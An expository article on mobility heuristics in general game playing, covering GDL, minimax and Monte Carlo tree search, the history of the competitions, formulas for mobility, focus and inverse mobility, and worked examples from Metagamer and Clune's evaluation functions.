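# Mobility heuristics in general game playing: how often having more moves helps across many games

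## Programs that play unfamiliar games

General game playing (GGP) is a branch of artificial intelligence research on programs that can play games they have not seen before, given only the rules. The chess machine Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on what its programmers knew about chess and could not play checkers. The programmers of a general game player do not know which game it will face, so anything they build in has to be useful in many different games.

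Many programs that play unfamiliar games have a built-in mobility heuristic. Mobility is the number of legal moves a player has in a position, and the heuristic is a rule of thumb that steers the program towards positions where it has many legal moves or its opponent has few. The rule takes no account of what a player must do to win, so a programmer can write it before knowing the game.

### What the program receives

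The usual format comes from an annual competition. *The International General Game Playing Competition* (Genesereth and Björnsson, 2013) reviews its history. At the start of each match, a central program called the game manager sends every player the rules, its role (white or black, say) and two time limits. The start clock limits how long the player may study the rules before the first move, and the play clock limits how long it may think about each move. One early sample match of tic-tac-toe allowed 90 seconds of study and 30 seconds a move, while *General Game Playing in AI Research and Education* (Thielscher, 2011) puts the typical time for learning a new game at around ten minutes. If a player misses the deadline for a move, the manager picks an arbitrary legal move for it. In the original format the manager also withheld the name of the game, so a program could not recognise "chess"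 by name and fetch a stored strategy.

The program receives the rules in Game Description Language (GDL), a logic language with a small fixed vocabulary. Schiffel and Thielscher explain that GDL can describe any game with finitely many players and finitely many legal moves in each position, as long as the game has no chance and no hidden information. Each player gets a payoff between 0 and 100 at the end, and several players can get 100 at once, so the game need not be purely competitive.

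Tic-tac-toe takes fewer than 50 lines. Four of its rules, lightly rewritten, look like this, where "<=" means "if", words with a capital letter are placeholders and "b" is a blank cell:

```
legal(Player, mark(Row, Col)) <= true(cell(Row, Col, b)) & true(control(Player))
next(cell(Row, Col, x)) <= does(white, mark(Row, Col)) & true(cell(Row, Col, b))
terminal <= line(x)
goal(white, 100) <= line(x)
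```

The *legal* relation lists the moves a player may make in the current position. A player may mark a cell if the cell is blank and it is that player's turn. The *next* relation gives the position that follows, so a blank cell that white marks will hold an x. *Terminal* identifies the positions where the game is over, and *goal* assigns payoffs to them. Other rules end the game when o has a line or the board is full, and give both players 50 for a draw. A game description must also include rules for what stays the same. Strass (2026), in the university lecture *Game Description Language*, reminds students that a marked cell keeps its mark only because a rule makes it so.

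A program can count legal moves from the first of these relations alone. In the opening position, white has nine. Black has one, a dummy move called *noop*, because GDL requires every player to move at every step, even when it is not their turn. After white's first mark, black has eight moves and white has only the dummy. Competition games must give every player at least one legal move until the game ends, so the count never drops to zero during play. The program does not use *goal* to count moves. Swapping the 100s and 0s in that relation, so that completing a line lost the game, would change good play but none of these counts.

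Measuring mobility takes little extra computation, since a program that looks ahead has to work out the legal moves anyway. But mobility counts moves without considering whether they help to win. In tic-tac-toe it is useless, because the player to move has one legal move for each blank cell, and every choice leaves the same number of blank cells.

### Looking ahead, and why it needs an evaluation function

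The classic way to choose a move is minimax search. The program builds a tree of its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own answers to those replies, and so on until every branch reaches the end of the game. It then works backwards from the payoffs. A position where the program moves is worth as much as the best position it can move to, and a position where the opponent moves is worth as much as the next position that is worst for the program, on the assumption that the opponent will choose it.

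This works for tic-tac-toe, which has about 5,000 distinct positions, but not for chess, which has more than 10^40. Even looking a few moves ahead takes a lot of computation, because the number of lines multiplies with each move. With 30 legal moves in every position, there are 729 million ways to play the next six moves (three by each side). The program therefore has to stop at some depth, and most of the positions where it stops will be unfinished games with no payoff yet. If the program gave them all the same value, every first move that did not lead quickly to a win or a loss would look equally good.

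An evaluation function fills the gap. It is a formula *E* that scores an unfinished position. The value *V* of a position *s*, searched to a remaining depth *d*, is then

- the payoff of *s*, if the game is over;
- *E*(*s*), if the game is not over but *d* = 0;
- otherwise the largest value of *V*(*s′*, *d* − 1) among the positions *s′* that one move can reach, or the smallest if the opponent is to move.

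A good evaluation function rises, more or less, as the real chance of reaching the goal rises, but it need not predict the payoff exactly. Programmers commonly build one as a weighted sum, *E*(*s*) = *w*₁*f*₁(*s*) + *w*₂*f*₂(*s*) + …, in which each feature *f* measures something about the position and each weight *w* sets how much that feature counts. In chess, the obvious features are the pieces each side still has.

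In the textbook *Learning to Play* (preface dated 2020), Plaat traces this combination of search and evaluation back to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing and forward to Deep Blue. It worked very well for a single known game because people could spend years on the features and weights. A general game player has only minutes to prepare and no human help, so it needs features that it can compute in any game. Mobility is about the most obvious candidate. Genesereth and Björnsson list it among the heuristics used in the first GGP programs, along with inverse mobility (keeping the opponent's moves few) and goal proximity (how closely a position resembles a winning one). They conclude that such heuristics generally beat random play but fail in some games.

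A feature unrelated to winning only adds noise, but one correlated with losing will make a program seek out bad positions, and deeper search will not necessarily correct this. *Simulation Control in General Game Playing Agents* (Finnsson and Björnsson, 2009) makes the same point about automatically learned evaluation functions, which in the worst case make a program pursue the wrong objectives.

### Playing games out instead

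Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) instead plays simulated games from the current position to the end. It chooses moves very quickly, with little analysis, and runs thousands of games if time allows. It rates each move by the average payoff of the simulated games that began with it. Because every simulated game reaches an end, the *goal* relation supplies its actual payoff, and the program never has to score an unfinished position.

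The program also keeps a tree of the positions near the start of these simulations and records how each move has done. *Recent Advances in General Game Playing* (Świechowski, Park and colleagues, 2015) divides each round into four steps. In selection, the program moves down the stored tree, choosing moves by their record. In expansion, it adds the first position it meets outside the tree. It then runs a playout, a quick game from that position to the end, picking legal moves at random in the simplest version. In back-propagation, it uses the payoff to update the average payoffs of the moves in the tree that led to it.

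Selection is the delicate step. A program that always picked the move with the best average so far would drop good moves after a little bad luck, and one that tried all moves equally would waste most of its time. The usual compromise is a rule called UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees). In position *s* the program picks the move *a* with the highest value of

*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *C* · √( ln *N*(*s*) / *N*(*s*, *a*) )

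Here *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the average payoff of the move so far, *N*(*s*) is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, and *N*(*s*, *a*) is the number of those in which the program chose that move. The constant *C* sets how strongly the rule favours moves with few trials. Finnsson and Björnsson used *C* = 40 with payoffs from 0 to 100. Suppose that after 100 simulations one move has 85 trials and an average of 60, and the only other move has 15 trials and an average of 50. The first scores about 69 and the second about 72, so the program tries the second next. Each trial of the second move shrinks its bonus for having few trials, so the program goes back to the first if the second keeps doing badly.

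The method suits GGP well because it only needs to be able to simulate the game. But random playouts are a crude guide, and much of the later work went into making them less random. Finnsson and Björnsson tested playouts that favoured moves with good average results in earlier simulations, in matches of 300 games against the plain random version. The guided version won 89% in Breakthrough, 59% in Othello and 55% in checkers, though the margin of error in checkers included an even result. The benefit varied widely between games even though the guidance was learned from payoffs.

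MCTS is also poorly suited to some games. Świechowski and colleagues report that it does better where each move brings the end nearer, as in Othello, where the board fills up. In chess, random players can shuffle pieces almost indefinitely unless a rule stops them. MCTS also does worse in games with "optimistic moves", which win quickly if the opponent misses the one right reply but otherwise leave the player worse off. Random opponents usually miss that reply, so the move looks good until the program has run a great many simulations.

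Programs that use Monte Carlo tree search can still use mobility to choose moves inside a playout, as the competition program MINI-Player does, or to score a playout that they cut short. In 2011 Thielscher listed as an open problem how to use concepts from the older evaluation functions to guide simulations.

### From Pitrat to Ludii

The idea of a general player is older than most of these methods. Jacques Pitrat, a French pioneer of artificial intelligence, published work in 1968 on a program that could in principle learn any chess-like board game from its rules. Few people followed him, and researchers instead competed to build programs for single games, especially chess.

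Pell (1992), in *METAGAME*, objected that the programmer did most of the interesting analysis in such contests, so a win was little evidence of the program's own ability. He imagined a researcher who will soon receive the rules of an unknown game, must write a program to play it, and will be paid according to the results. Others in the field could name the champion chess program, if the game turned out to be chess. They could also recommend fast search, but the search would need an evaluation function, and they had little advice on how to write one. Pell gave mobility as an example of a feature that people were beginning to see as important in a variety of games.

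Pell's remedy was a tournament on computer-generated games that no human had analysed. *METAGAME in symmetric chess-like games* describes a generator that draws on a class of games covering most aspects of chess, shogi and checkers, and varies such things as the size of the board and the way the pieces move. Pell also wanted time limits before and during play, much like the later start and play clocks.

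The competition that made GGP a research field began in 2005 at the conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in Pittsburgh, with nine teams and a $10,000 prize. Its Stanford organisers often modified familiar games, such as by putting checkers on a cylindrical board or playing tic-tac-toe on nine boards at once. The first two winners, Jim Clune's Cluneplayer and then Fluxplayer from Dresden, both used traditional tree search with an evaluation function. In the last game of the 2006 final, Cluneplayer's evaluation gave heavy weight to restricting its opponent's moves. The game was a form of checkers with forced captures, so Cluneplayer restricted those moves by giving away its own pieces.

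CadiaPlayer, from Reykjavik University, won the competition in 2007 with MCTS, and won again in 2008 and 2012. According to CADIA, the laboratory that built it, the 2007 preliminaries lasted eight days and included more than 40 different games. Genesereth and Björnsson call MCTS the most significant improvement in the field and wrote in 2013 that almost every GGP program used some version of it. Björnsson helped to build CadiaPlayer, so he is not a neutral judge, but their assessment is supported by the wins in 2009 and 2010 of Ary, another simulation-based program.

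The competition ran until 2016, and by then GDL had become a problem. *Regular Games* (Miernik, Szykuła and colleagues, 2026) attributes the language's decline to slow logical reasoning and to the work of describing every game from scratch, without built-in concepts such as a board or a piece. Slow reasoning matters a good deal for a method that depends on simulating many games.

Ludii, a software system presented in 2020, describes games in ludemes, which are ready-made units for things such as boards, pieces and common kinds of move. It has a few thousand keywords where GDL has a handful, so its descriptions are shorter. Miernik and colleagues say that it also runs faster than the fastest GDL reasoners. Its many hundreds of games, most of them traditional, are a far better sample for testing whether a rule of thumb works in games generally than the few dozen a competition could get through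 in a year.

*Regular Games*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, describes rules as a finite automaton, a network of nodes joined by permitted steps, and compiles them into ordinary program code. Its developers report speeds typically 10 to 20 times those of Ludii. They also mention related research in which people write each game by hand in a normal programming language and train learning programs on it through a common interface. GDL is at least still taught, since Strass's lecture belongs to a 2026 course.

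Faster simulation gives a program more evidence about the game it is playing, but it does not help a programmer decide what to build in beforehand. A programmer who makes the program prefer more moves must do so without seeing the goal, which the program receives later with the rest of the rules. The programmer is in effect betting on what most goals are like. Some writers on the theory of agents have made a much broader bet of the same kind, that agents with most goals do better by keeping their options open. In games, at least, one can count how often preferring more moves helps when nobody knows the goal in advance.

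## How mobility, inverse mobility and focus are computed

To make a program prefer more moves, a programmer has to turn the preference into a number that the program can work out in any position of any game. *Heuristic Search*, a lesson from Stanford's course on general game playing, does it in three lines of code. It defines a player's mobility in position *s* as

mobility(*s*) = 100 × *L*(*s*) / *F*

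Here *L*(*s*) is the number of legal moves the player has in *s*, and *F* is the number of different moves it could make anywhere in the game. The lesson also defines an opposite heuristic, focus, which rewards a player for having few moves:

focus(*s*) = 100 − mobility(*s*)

*F* is the same in every position of a game, so dividing by it never changes which of two positions scores higher. But it puts the score on the same 0–100 scale as payoffs, and the lesson's search code directly compares the payoffs of finished games with the heuristic's scores for positions where the search stopped early. In chess, White has 20 legal moves at the start, and there are about 1,800 ways for a queen or a knight to get from one square to another, so White's mobility is about 1 and its focus about 99. A program that used mobility alone would take a draw worth 50 over almost any unfinished game, while one that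 used focus alone would turn down that draw, and even a guaranteed payoff of 90, to reach an unfinished position with few moves.

The lesson also mentions versions that look further ahead. A program can count the moves available *n* steps ahead, which can show when a piece is about to be trapped. Or it can count the different positions reachable within *n* steps, which may be fewer because different sequences of moves can lead to the same position. Both take more computation than counting the current legal moves, since the program has to generate the positions in between.

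*General Game Heuristic Prediction Based on Ludeme Descriptions* (Stephenson, Soemers and colleagues, 2021) lists two related heuristics for Ludii, a system with many hundreds of traditional games. Mobility is the number of legal moves, and Influence is the number of legal moves with distinct destinations. If two pieces can move to the same square, Mobility counts two moves and Influence counts one. Each heuristic also has a negatively weighted version. Negatively weighted Mobility ranks unfinished positions exactly as focus does, because −*M* and 100 − *M* differ only by a constant.

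### Counting the opponent's moves as well

All these formulas can ignore the opponent. Relative mobility includes the opponent by subtracting the opponent's number of legal moves from the player's. In *Heuristic Evaluation Functions for General Game Playing*, Clune (2011) treats mobility, payoff and termination as the three main elements of any game, and uses a scaled version of this difference, which he calls "control".

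Programmers still use the plain difference in move counts. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026), a behavioural study of humans and language agents, rates Othello moves with a five-move minimax search. Its evaluation function adds up values for the squares each side holds, plus five points for each extra legal move one side has over the other. Once fewer than ten cells are empty, it also adds three points for each extra disc. Finished games score about plus or minus 10,000, so no lead in moves can outweigh a win, which avoids the problem with the 0–100 scale.

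A ratio can replace the difference. *Cumulative mobility*, from *Learning to Play Two-Player Perfect-Information Games without Knowledge* (2020), scores a finished game instead of an unfinished position. Let *M*₁ be the average number of moves the first player had on its turns during the game, and *M*₂ the same average for the second player. The score is

- *M*₁ / *M*₂ if the first player won;
- −*M*₂ / *M*₁ if the second player won;
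- 0 for a draw.

If the first player averaged 12 moves and the opponent 8, a win scores 1.5 and a loss about −0.67. If the averages are reversed, a win scores about 0.67 and a loss −1.5. A win therefore always scores higher than a draw for the first player, and the move counts only affect the ranking among wins and among losses.

A programmer can also consider only the opponent's moves, but sources use the term "inverse mobility" in two ways. In their history of the competition, Genesereth and Björnsson use it for keeping the opponent's moves few. Thielscher (2008), in the conference tutorial *General Game Playing*, uses it for having few moves oneself, and *Heuristic Search* likewise describes focus as the inverse of mobility. A program that restricts itself will often play quite different moves from one that restricts its opponent. From here on, inverse mobility means that the opponent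 has few legal moves, and focus means that the player itself has few. On the percentage scale, inverse mobility is 100 minus the opponent's mobility.

### The reasons for each

The Chessprogramming wiki's *Mobility* page gives the basic argument for mobility, that a player with more choices has a stronger position. Suppose that each legal move has a one in ten chance of being good, independently of the others. A player with three moves then has at least one good move 27% of the time, and a player with 30 moves has one 96% of the time. The argument applies without knowledge of the goal, but it assumes that extra moves are as likely to be good as the rest, which is often false. For example, a rook that can shuffle along its own back row adds several legal moves but perhaps no good ones.

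Mobility may also be a proxy for other advantages. Thielscher notes that having fewer moves in chess tends to mean having fewer pieces, weaker pieces or less control of the board, and that a player in check has relatively few moves. A general program can therefore roughly measure material by counting moves, even if it cannot identify pieces. He adds that in many games it is bad to be cornered or forced to move.

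Some evidence from chess suggests that mobility is more than a count of pieces. The wiki describes a study by Eliot Slater of 350 tournament games in which material was still even after the 20th move. Slater found a definite correlation between a player's mobility and the number of games won. A material lead at move 20 can't explain this correlation, but the study doesn't show that the extra moves caused the wins. The stronger player may have reached positions that were better in several ways, including mobility.

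Inverse mobility applies the same argument to the opponent. The fewer replies the opponent has, the smaller the chance that one of them is good, and an opponent with a single legal move must play it, however bad it is. *Heuristic Search* says it is often better to restrict the opponent while keeping one's own options open, which relative mobility rewards.

The lesson gives a very different reason for focus, which is that having fewer moves narrows the search. If every position had ten legal moves instead of 30, the program could look almost nine moves ahead with the work it would otherwise need to look six ahead. Looking further ahead may well help it choose a better move.

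Restricting its own moves saves a program computation but does not improve its position. A perfect player, which could search to the end of every game, would gain nothing from the saving. Inverse mobility also narrows the search, because the tree includes the opponent's moves, and the program keeps all of its own choices.

In some games, having few moves is also good in itself. Thielscher's examples are Suicide Chess and Nothello, a reversed Othello, where a player may want to lose pieces. Focus would probably help a program in these games, though for a reason unrelated to how much computation search takes.

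### A small position in numbers

Take a made-up game on a three-by-three board. White and Black have two pieces each, a piece moves one step in any direction to an empty square, and there are no captures. White is to move here:

```
3   W  .  .
2   .  .  .
1   B  W  B
    a  b  c
```

White's piece on a3 can go to a2, b2 or b3, and its piece on b1 can go to a2, b2 or c2, so White has six legal moves. An empty board has 40 possible steps from one square to a neighbouring one, so White's mobility is 100 × 6/40 = 15 and its focus is 85. Its influence is only 4, because both pieces can reach a2 and b2.

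If it were Black's turn, Black would have four moves: a1 to a2 or b2, and c1 to b2 or c2. That gives Black a mobility of 10, so White's inverse mobility is 90 and its relative mobility is 6 − 4 = 2.

The wider versions produce much larger numbers. If White moves, Black replies and White moves again, there are 134 possible sequences but only 84 different final positions. For example, if Black replies with a1 to a2, White reaches the same position whether it plays a3 to b3 before or after b1 to c2.

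The table compares two moves for the piece on a3, one sideways to b3 and the other diagonally to the centre, b2. For each resulting position, it shows how many moves each player would have if it were their turn.

| Measure | After a3 to b3 | After a3 to b2 | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| White's legal moves | 8 | 7 | |
| Black's legal moves | 4 | 2 | |
| Mobility | 20 | 17.5 | b3 |
| Focus | 80 | 82.5 | b2 |
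| Influence | 5 | 5 | neither |
| Inverse mobility | 90 | 95 | b2 |
| Relative mobility | 4 | 5 | b2 |

Mobility scores b3 higher, while relative mobility and focus score b2 higher. Moving to b2 leaves White with one move fewer, because Black's pieces block the piece in the centre and that piece blocks White's own piece on b1. But it also takes two moves from Black, which raises b2's relative mobility. Focus scores b2 higher only because White has fewer moves there. Which move is better depends on the goal, which the game does not have yet. b2 looks promising if White wins by leaving Black without a move, but b3 is clearly more useful if White wins by getting both its pieces to the top row.

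### What goes wrong when a program counts moves

The table lists the number of moves White would have just after moving, when it was Black's turn. A program that reads its rules in GDL cannot compute this as easily, because after either b3 or b2 White's only legal move is the dummy *noop*, so White's mobility is the same in both cases.

Relative mobility is also affected, though less obviously. It is 1 − 4 = −3 after b3 and 1 − 2 = −1 after b2, so it depends entirely on Black's moves. One step later it is White's turn and Black has only the *noop*, so relative mobility depends entirely on White's moves. The same heuristic therefore acts as inverse mobility when the search stops at an odd depth and as plain mobility when it stops at an even one.

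A programmer writing for a single game can easily fix this by making the program work out both players' moves regardless of whose turn it is. A general program would first have to find the part of the rules that records whose turn it is, and GDL does not label that part. The word *control* in the tic-tac-toe rules is just a name chosen by whoever wrote them. It is simpler to count each player's moves only on its own turns, as cumulative mobility does, or to compare relative mobility only between positions where the same player is on turn.

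Passing causes a related error. An Othello player who cannot place a disc has to pass, and a GDL description must list the pass as a legal move, so that player has the same mobility as one who can place a disc on exactly one square.

A legal-move count can also be too high because several moves have the same effect. If a player can place either of two identical counters on a square, and the rules give each counter its own name, the player has two legal moves for every empty square, though the choice makes no difference to play. Influence counts these two moves as one because they have the same destination. But it can also combine moves that lead to different positions, as on the small board when White moves to b2 from a3 or from b1. Counting distinct next positions keeps those moves separate, but requires generating each position. It still counts the named counters twice if the game description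 records which one is on the board, because the program then treats as different two positions that a person would consider the same.

Chess writers have long disagreed about what to count as mobility. Dap Hartmann, in a paper on the notion of mobility, lists four versions: legal moves, pseudo-legal moves (which may leave one's own king in check), squares attacked, and distinct squares attacked. He found that the four correlate highly in 60,177 positions from grandmaster games, so the choice may not matter much in chess. This is weak evidence for general game playing, because it comes from one game with one set of pieces. GDL also has no built-in notion of a square or an attack, so a program would have to infer these from the rules before it could count attacked squares.

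The hardest fault to remove is that the number of moves depends on how the rules are written. Thielscher's tutorial includes Double Tic-Tac-Toe, two boards played side by side. If the description treats a mark on each board as a single move, the first player has 9 × 9 = 81 opening moves. A program that recognises the boards as independent can treat them as two separate choices of nine, or 18 possible marks. Using percentages does not remove the difference, because after the first turn the next player has 64 of the 81 pairs of marks (79%) but 16 of the 18 single marks (89%).

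The same problem arises in Amazons, a game that people play. Each player has four queens on a ten-by-ten board. On each turn, a player moves a queen as in chess, then shoots an arrow from the queen's new square. The arrow also travels like a chess queen, and it blocks the square where it lands for the rest of the game. A player who cannot move loses. *An Empirical Evaluation of Two General Game Systems* (Piette, Stephenson and colleagues, 2019) prints the rules in Ludii and in a rival language, Regular Boardgames. The queen's step and the arrow shot form one move in Regular Boardgames but two consecutive moves by the same player in Ludii.

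In the opening position, White's mobility is 80 in Ludii, which counts the queens' possible steps, and 2,176 in Regular Boardgames, which counts complete turns, each combining a step with an arrow that could follow it. Once White has moved a queen, Ludii instead counts the squares that queen can shoot at. There are 16 if it has moved to the nearest corner and up to 32 if it has moved to the middle of the board. A program that looked one step ahead in Ludii would therefore choose its queen's move by the number of arrows it could shoot, not by how freely its queens could move next turn.

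The two descriptions can rank positions in opposite orders. Suppose a player has six queen steps in one position, each followed by three possible arrows, and five queen steps in another, each followed by four. The move counts are six and five in Ludii, but 18 and 20 in Regular Boardgames. A program that prefers more moves would therefore choose the first position in Ludii and the second in Regular Boardgames, although the rules of Amazons are the same in both.

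## Evaluation functions that derive mobility from the rules

The number of legal moves can change sharply from one turn to the next. For a steadier measure, some early general players didn't rely only on the current count and used the rules to estimate how many moves each kind of piece tends to provide. They then valued the pieces accordingly.

### Piece values from an empty board

*Strategy generation and evaluation for meta-game playing* (Pell, 1993) describes Metagamer, a program that plays computer-generated games in the family of chess, shogi and checkers. Metagamer builds an evaluation function from a game's rules and passes it to a general search program. It does not learn from experience, so it has to estimate each piece's value from the rules.

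This was easier than it would have been in GDL because Pell's game language has words for boards, pieces, movements and captures. Metagamer can look up how a piece moves, place it on each square of an otherwise empty board and count the squares it can reach. The idea came from chess, where the usual piece values (9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight, 1 for a pawn) roughly follow the average number of moves on an empty board. In *deriving piece values from mobility*, Pell (1993) asked a Usenet newsgroup who had first noticed this, then posted Metagamer's figures for chess.

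The figures combine two measures. Static mobility is the number of squares a piece can reach in one move. Eventual mobility counts every square the piece could ever reach, giving less weight to squares that take more moves to reach. Metagamer takes the maximum and the average of each measure over all starting squares, then adds the four numbers.

The posted values fit a rule for eventual mobility in which a square *n* moves away counts (1/2)ⁿ. From any square, a rook can reach 14 squares in one move and the other 49 in two, so its eventual mobility is 1 + 14/2 + 49/4 = 20.25, where the 1 is for the square it already occupies. Since a rook's mobility is the same from every square, its four numbers are 14, 14, 20.25 and 20.25, which total 68.5. The queen scores 95.7, the bishop 44.7, the knight 39.9 and the pawn 5.6.

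Noam Elkies, a Harvard mathematician, pointed out in the newsgroup that counting moves overvalues the bishop, because it can never leave the squares of one colour. Eventual mobility partly corrects for this. A bishop averages 8.75 moves and a knight 5.25, but the knight's average eventual mobility is slightly higher, at 11.8 compared with the bishop's 10.9. Elkies also asked about invented pieces, and Metagamer valued a combined rook and knight at 85.1, a little below the queen. Being able to value invented pieces matters more to a general player than recovering the known chess values, because a new game may well have pieces that nobody has valued.

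The king scores 37.1, less than a knight. This is a reasonable measure of how freely a king moves but an absurd value for the king, because losing the king loses the game. Counting moves on an empty board cannot account for how important the goal makes a piece. Metagamer has a separate term for pieces that a player must not lose, but Pell had switched it off to show the effect of mobility alone.

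Metagamer also uses dynamic mobility, the moves that pieces have in the current position. It computes only this mobility value for pieces that must jump over another piece to move, since they have no moves on an empty board.

Pell ran a tournament between different versions of Metagamer, on generated games that he had not seen in advance. He concludes that the program's built-in knowledge was useful in those games. That knowledge includes threats to capture and the goals of the game as well as mobility, so we cannot tell from this conclusion how much mobility contributed.

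### Generated games that reward having no moves

A player in one of these games may have to get a piece to a certain square, remove all pieces of a certain kind, or reach a position where one of the players cannot move. Pell's definition of the class requires every game to specify whether a player with no legal moves wins, draws or loses. A generated game can therefore reward a player for running out of moves. *METAGAME Game-Playing Workbench 2.0.0* also lists ready-made definitions of "lose_chess" and "lose_checkers" next to the ordinary versions of those games.

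How often the generator produces such a game depends on its settings. Wherever the rules leave a choice open, the generator picks an option at random, with probabilities that a person can adjust. Whoever set those probabilities therefore partly determined the mix of goals over which one might ask whether mobility usually helps.

In turncoat-chess, the generated game that Pell analyses in detail, a player wins by starting a turn with no legal moves. Each side has five pieces on a five-by-five board. Pieces can capture others on their own side, and two of the three kinds change sides when they promote. The simplest plan is for a player to capture all but one of their own pieces, then promote the last one so that it goes to the opponent.

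A program that always preferred more moves would keep the pieces it needed to lose. One that always preferred fewer moves could also go wrong. Pell's plan uses a firefly, which can move in many ways, to capture the other pieces. The opponent can respond by promoting pieces into slugs and handing them over. Slugs move very little and are hard to promote, so a player left with several of them has few moves but may be far from having none.

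Pell had analysed the game for only 20 minutes and had not played it against anyone, so better strategies may exist. He concludes that this kind of analysis would be hard to reproduce with a simple general-purpose evaluation function.

### From legal moves to stable features

GDL has no words for boards or pieces, so a program that reads it has to discover them. In 2007 Clune published a method that does this and also estimates relative mobility. The method replaces the real game with a much simpler one whose value the program can calculate exactly. The simple game has three main quantities:

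- *P*, the payoff the position seems to promise, from 0 to 100;
- *C*, or control, a scaled version of relative mobility, from −1 to 1;
- *T*, the probability that the game is over.

The program estimates all three from features of the position, which it first has to find. It scans the rules for expressions such as "a cell that contains a black king". It also makes more specific versions of general expressions, such as by replacing "a piece" with each kind of piece in turn. Clune's program can turn an expression into a number in three main ways:

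- It can count how many times the expression is true, which gives the number of black kings on the board.
- It can measure distance along an ordering in the rules. If red pieces are on rows 2 and 5, their distances from row 8 are 6 and 3.
- It can measure how much of a compound condition is true. In Connect-4, three in a row scores 0.75 because it meets three quarters of the winning condition.

If red and black pieces play matching roles in the rules, the program also creates a feature for the difference between their numbers.

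Next, it discards features that fluctuate too much. It collects sample positions by playing random moves, calculates each feature in every position, and works out

stability = variance over all sample positions ÷ average squared change between successive positions

Suppose a game lasts 50 steps and has a step counter. The counter's values from 0 to 50 have a variance of about 217, and it changes by 1 each step, so its stability is about 217. A marker that flips between 0 and 1 to show whose turn it is also changes by 1 each step, but its variance is 0.25, so its stability is only 0.25. The reasoning is that a quantity that changes gradually is more useful for predicting where the game is heading than one that jumps about.

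To estimate *P*, the program takes pairs of made-up positions that differ in only one feature, applies the payoff rules to each as if the game were over, and compares the results. A feature that raises the payoff gets a positive weight, one that lowers it gets a negative weight, and one that makes no difference is left out. More stable features get larger weights.

Control starts from an actual count of legal moves. If *R* and *B* are the numbers of moves available to red and black in a position, then

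*C* = (*R* − *B*) / (largest value of *R* + *B* in any position)

The program cannot check every position, so it uses the largest total in its sample. If red has 12 moves, black has 8 and the largest total is 40, control is 0.1. With more than two players, *B* is the total for all the opponents.

The program then uses least squares regression to find the weighted sum of stable features that best fits the measured control values. In play, it uses this sum instead of counting moves. This should also reduce the problem with GDL's dummy moves, because the features are things like piece counts, and the regression mostly captures how many extra moves a piece provides on average over both players' turns.

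The program estimates *T* by regression too, using 1 for finished positions and 0 for unfinished ones. The purpose of *T* is to make control matter more early in the game and payoff matter more near the end. The final score is

*v* = *T*·*P* + (1 − *T*)·((50 + 50·*C*)·S_C + S_P·*P*)

Clune describes this as a lottery. With probability *T* the game ends now and pays *P*. Otherwise, the payoff depends on control with probability S_C and is *P* with probability S_P. S_C and S_P come from the stability of the control and payoff functions, evidently rescaled to add up to 1.

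The paper's text gives the control payoff as 100·*C*, which differs from the formula, 50 + 50·*C*. The formula makes more sense because it ranges from 0 to 100 and equals 50 when both players have the same number of moves. With 100·*C*, equal mobility would give a payoff of 0, and a player with fewer moves than the opponent would get a negative payoff.

A more serious concern is that the method never checks whether mobility helps, although the results of its random sample games could be used to test whether the side with more moves tended to win. It always counts more control as better, and the weight it gives to control depends on how steadily control changes.

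### One king ahead in cylinder checkers

Cylinder checkers, a game from the 2006 competition, shows how much this matters. The left and right edges of the board join to form a cylinder, and players must capture when they can. The game ends after 50 moves, or earlier if a player cannot move, and the payoff depends on the difference in the number of pieces. After ten minutes of analysis, Clune's program produced these estimates for red:

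```
P = 50 + 10 × (all red pieces − all black pieces)
C = 0.087 × (red kings − black kings)
    + 0.042 × (red ordinary pieces − black ordinary pieces)
T = 0.083 − 0.002 × (steps left before step 50)
S_P = 0.341     S_C = 0.659
```

Suppose that red is one king ahead, the ordinary pieces are level, and 20 steps remain. Then *P* = 60, *C* = 0.087 and *T* = 0.083 − 0.04 = 0.043, so

*v* = 0.043 × 60 + 0.957 × (54.35 × 0.659 + 0.341 × 60) ≈ 56.4

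A level position scores 50, so the extra king is worth about 6.4 points. Control accounts for about 2.7 of those points and payoff for the other 3.7. An extra ordinary piece would be worth about 5.0 points. The payoff rules treat the two kinds of piece alike, so the king's higher value comes entirely from its additional moves.

If the goal were reversed, so that the player with fewer pieces got the higher payoff, the legal moves and the random sample games would stay the same, and so would *C*, *T*, S_P and S_C. Only *P* would change, to 40 for the position with an extra red king. The score would then be about 49.1, just below the 50 for a level position. The extra king would now count against red, but the control term would cancel most of the penalty.

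Estimating mobility from piece counts avoids the mistake Cluneplayer made in the 2006 final, when it gave away pieces to force captures. Restricting the opponent for a single turn earns no credit under the 2007 formula for control, and losing a piece lowers red's score.

The termination estimate, *T*, affects the evaluation less than intended. With the published coefficients, *T* is slightly negative at the start of the game, which is impossible for a probability, and reaches only 0.083 at step 50, when the game is certainly over. The weight on control, (1 − *T*)·S_C, therefore falls only from about 0.67 to 0.60 over the whole game. A straight line fits termination poorly because the true value stays at 0 until the game ends and then jumps to 1.

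### What was left of mobility in other games

In chess, Clune's program found no stable features that affected the payoff, which is unsurprising because adding a queen does not by itself produce checkmate. The evaluation function therefore measured only control. The program estimated control mainly from the pieces on the board. The only other feature it used was the number of empty squares on each player's back row, probably because clearing that row lets the stronger pieces out.

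The table compares the resulting piece weights with the usual chess values and with Metagamer's figures, all rescaled so that a queen is worth 9.

| Piece | Usual value | Average moves on an empty board | Metagamer's four mobility terms | Clune's control weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Rook | 5 | 5.5 | 6.4 | 8.5 |
| Bishop | 3 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| Knight | 3 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
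| Pawn | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

All three calculations rank the pieces correctly, or nearly so, without using the goal of chess, but the values they assign are less accurate. Clune's weights make a rook almost as valuable as a queen and a knight worth nearly ten pawns. All three undervalue pawns, which have few moves but can become queens. The match with the usual values is good evidence that mobility and material overlap in chess, but not of how far they overlap in other games.

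In Othello, the program found no stable features that predicted control, so its evaluation function left out mobility and used only the payoff estimate, which counted discs in the corners and along the edges. This is sensible, because collecting as many discs as possible is a poor strategy for most of the game. But the weights look noisy, since the lower right corner has a weight of 3.361 and the upper left only 0.789, even though the symmetry of the board and starting position makes them equivalent.

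Othello programmers use mobility, as in the minimax search described earlier, so the absence of a control term does not mean that mobility is useless in Othello. The number of moves depends on how the discs are arranged and can change a lot from turn to turn, so a method that looks for stable predictors may well miss mobility.

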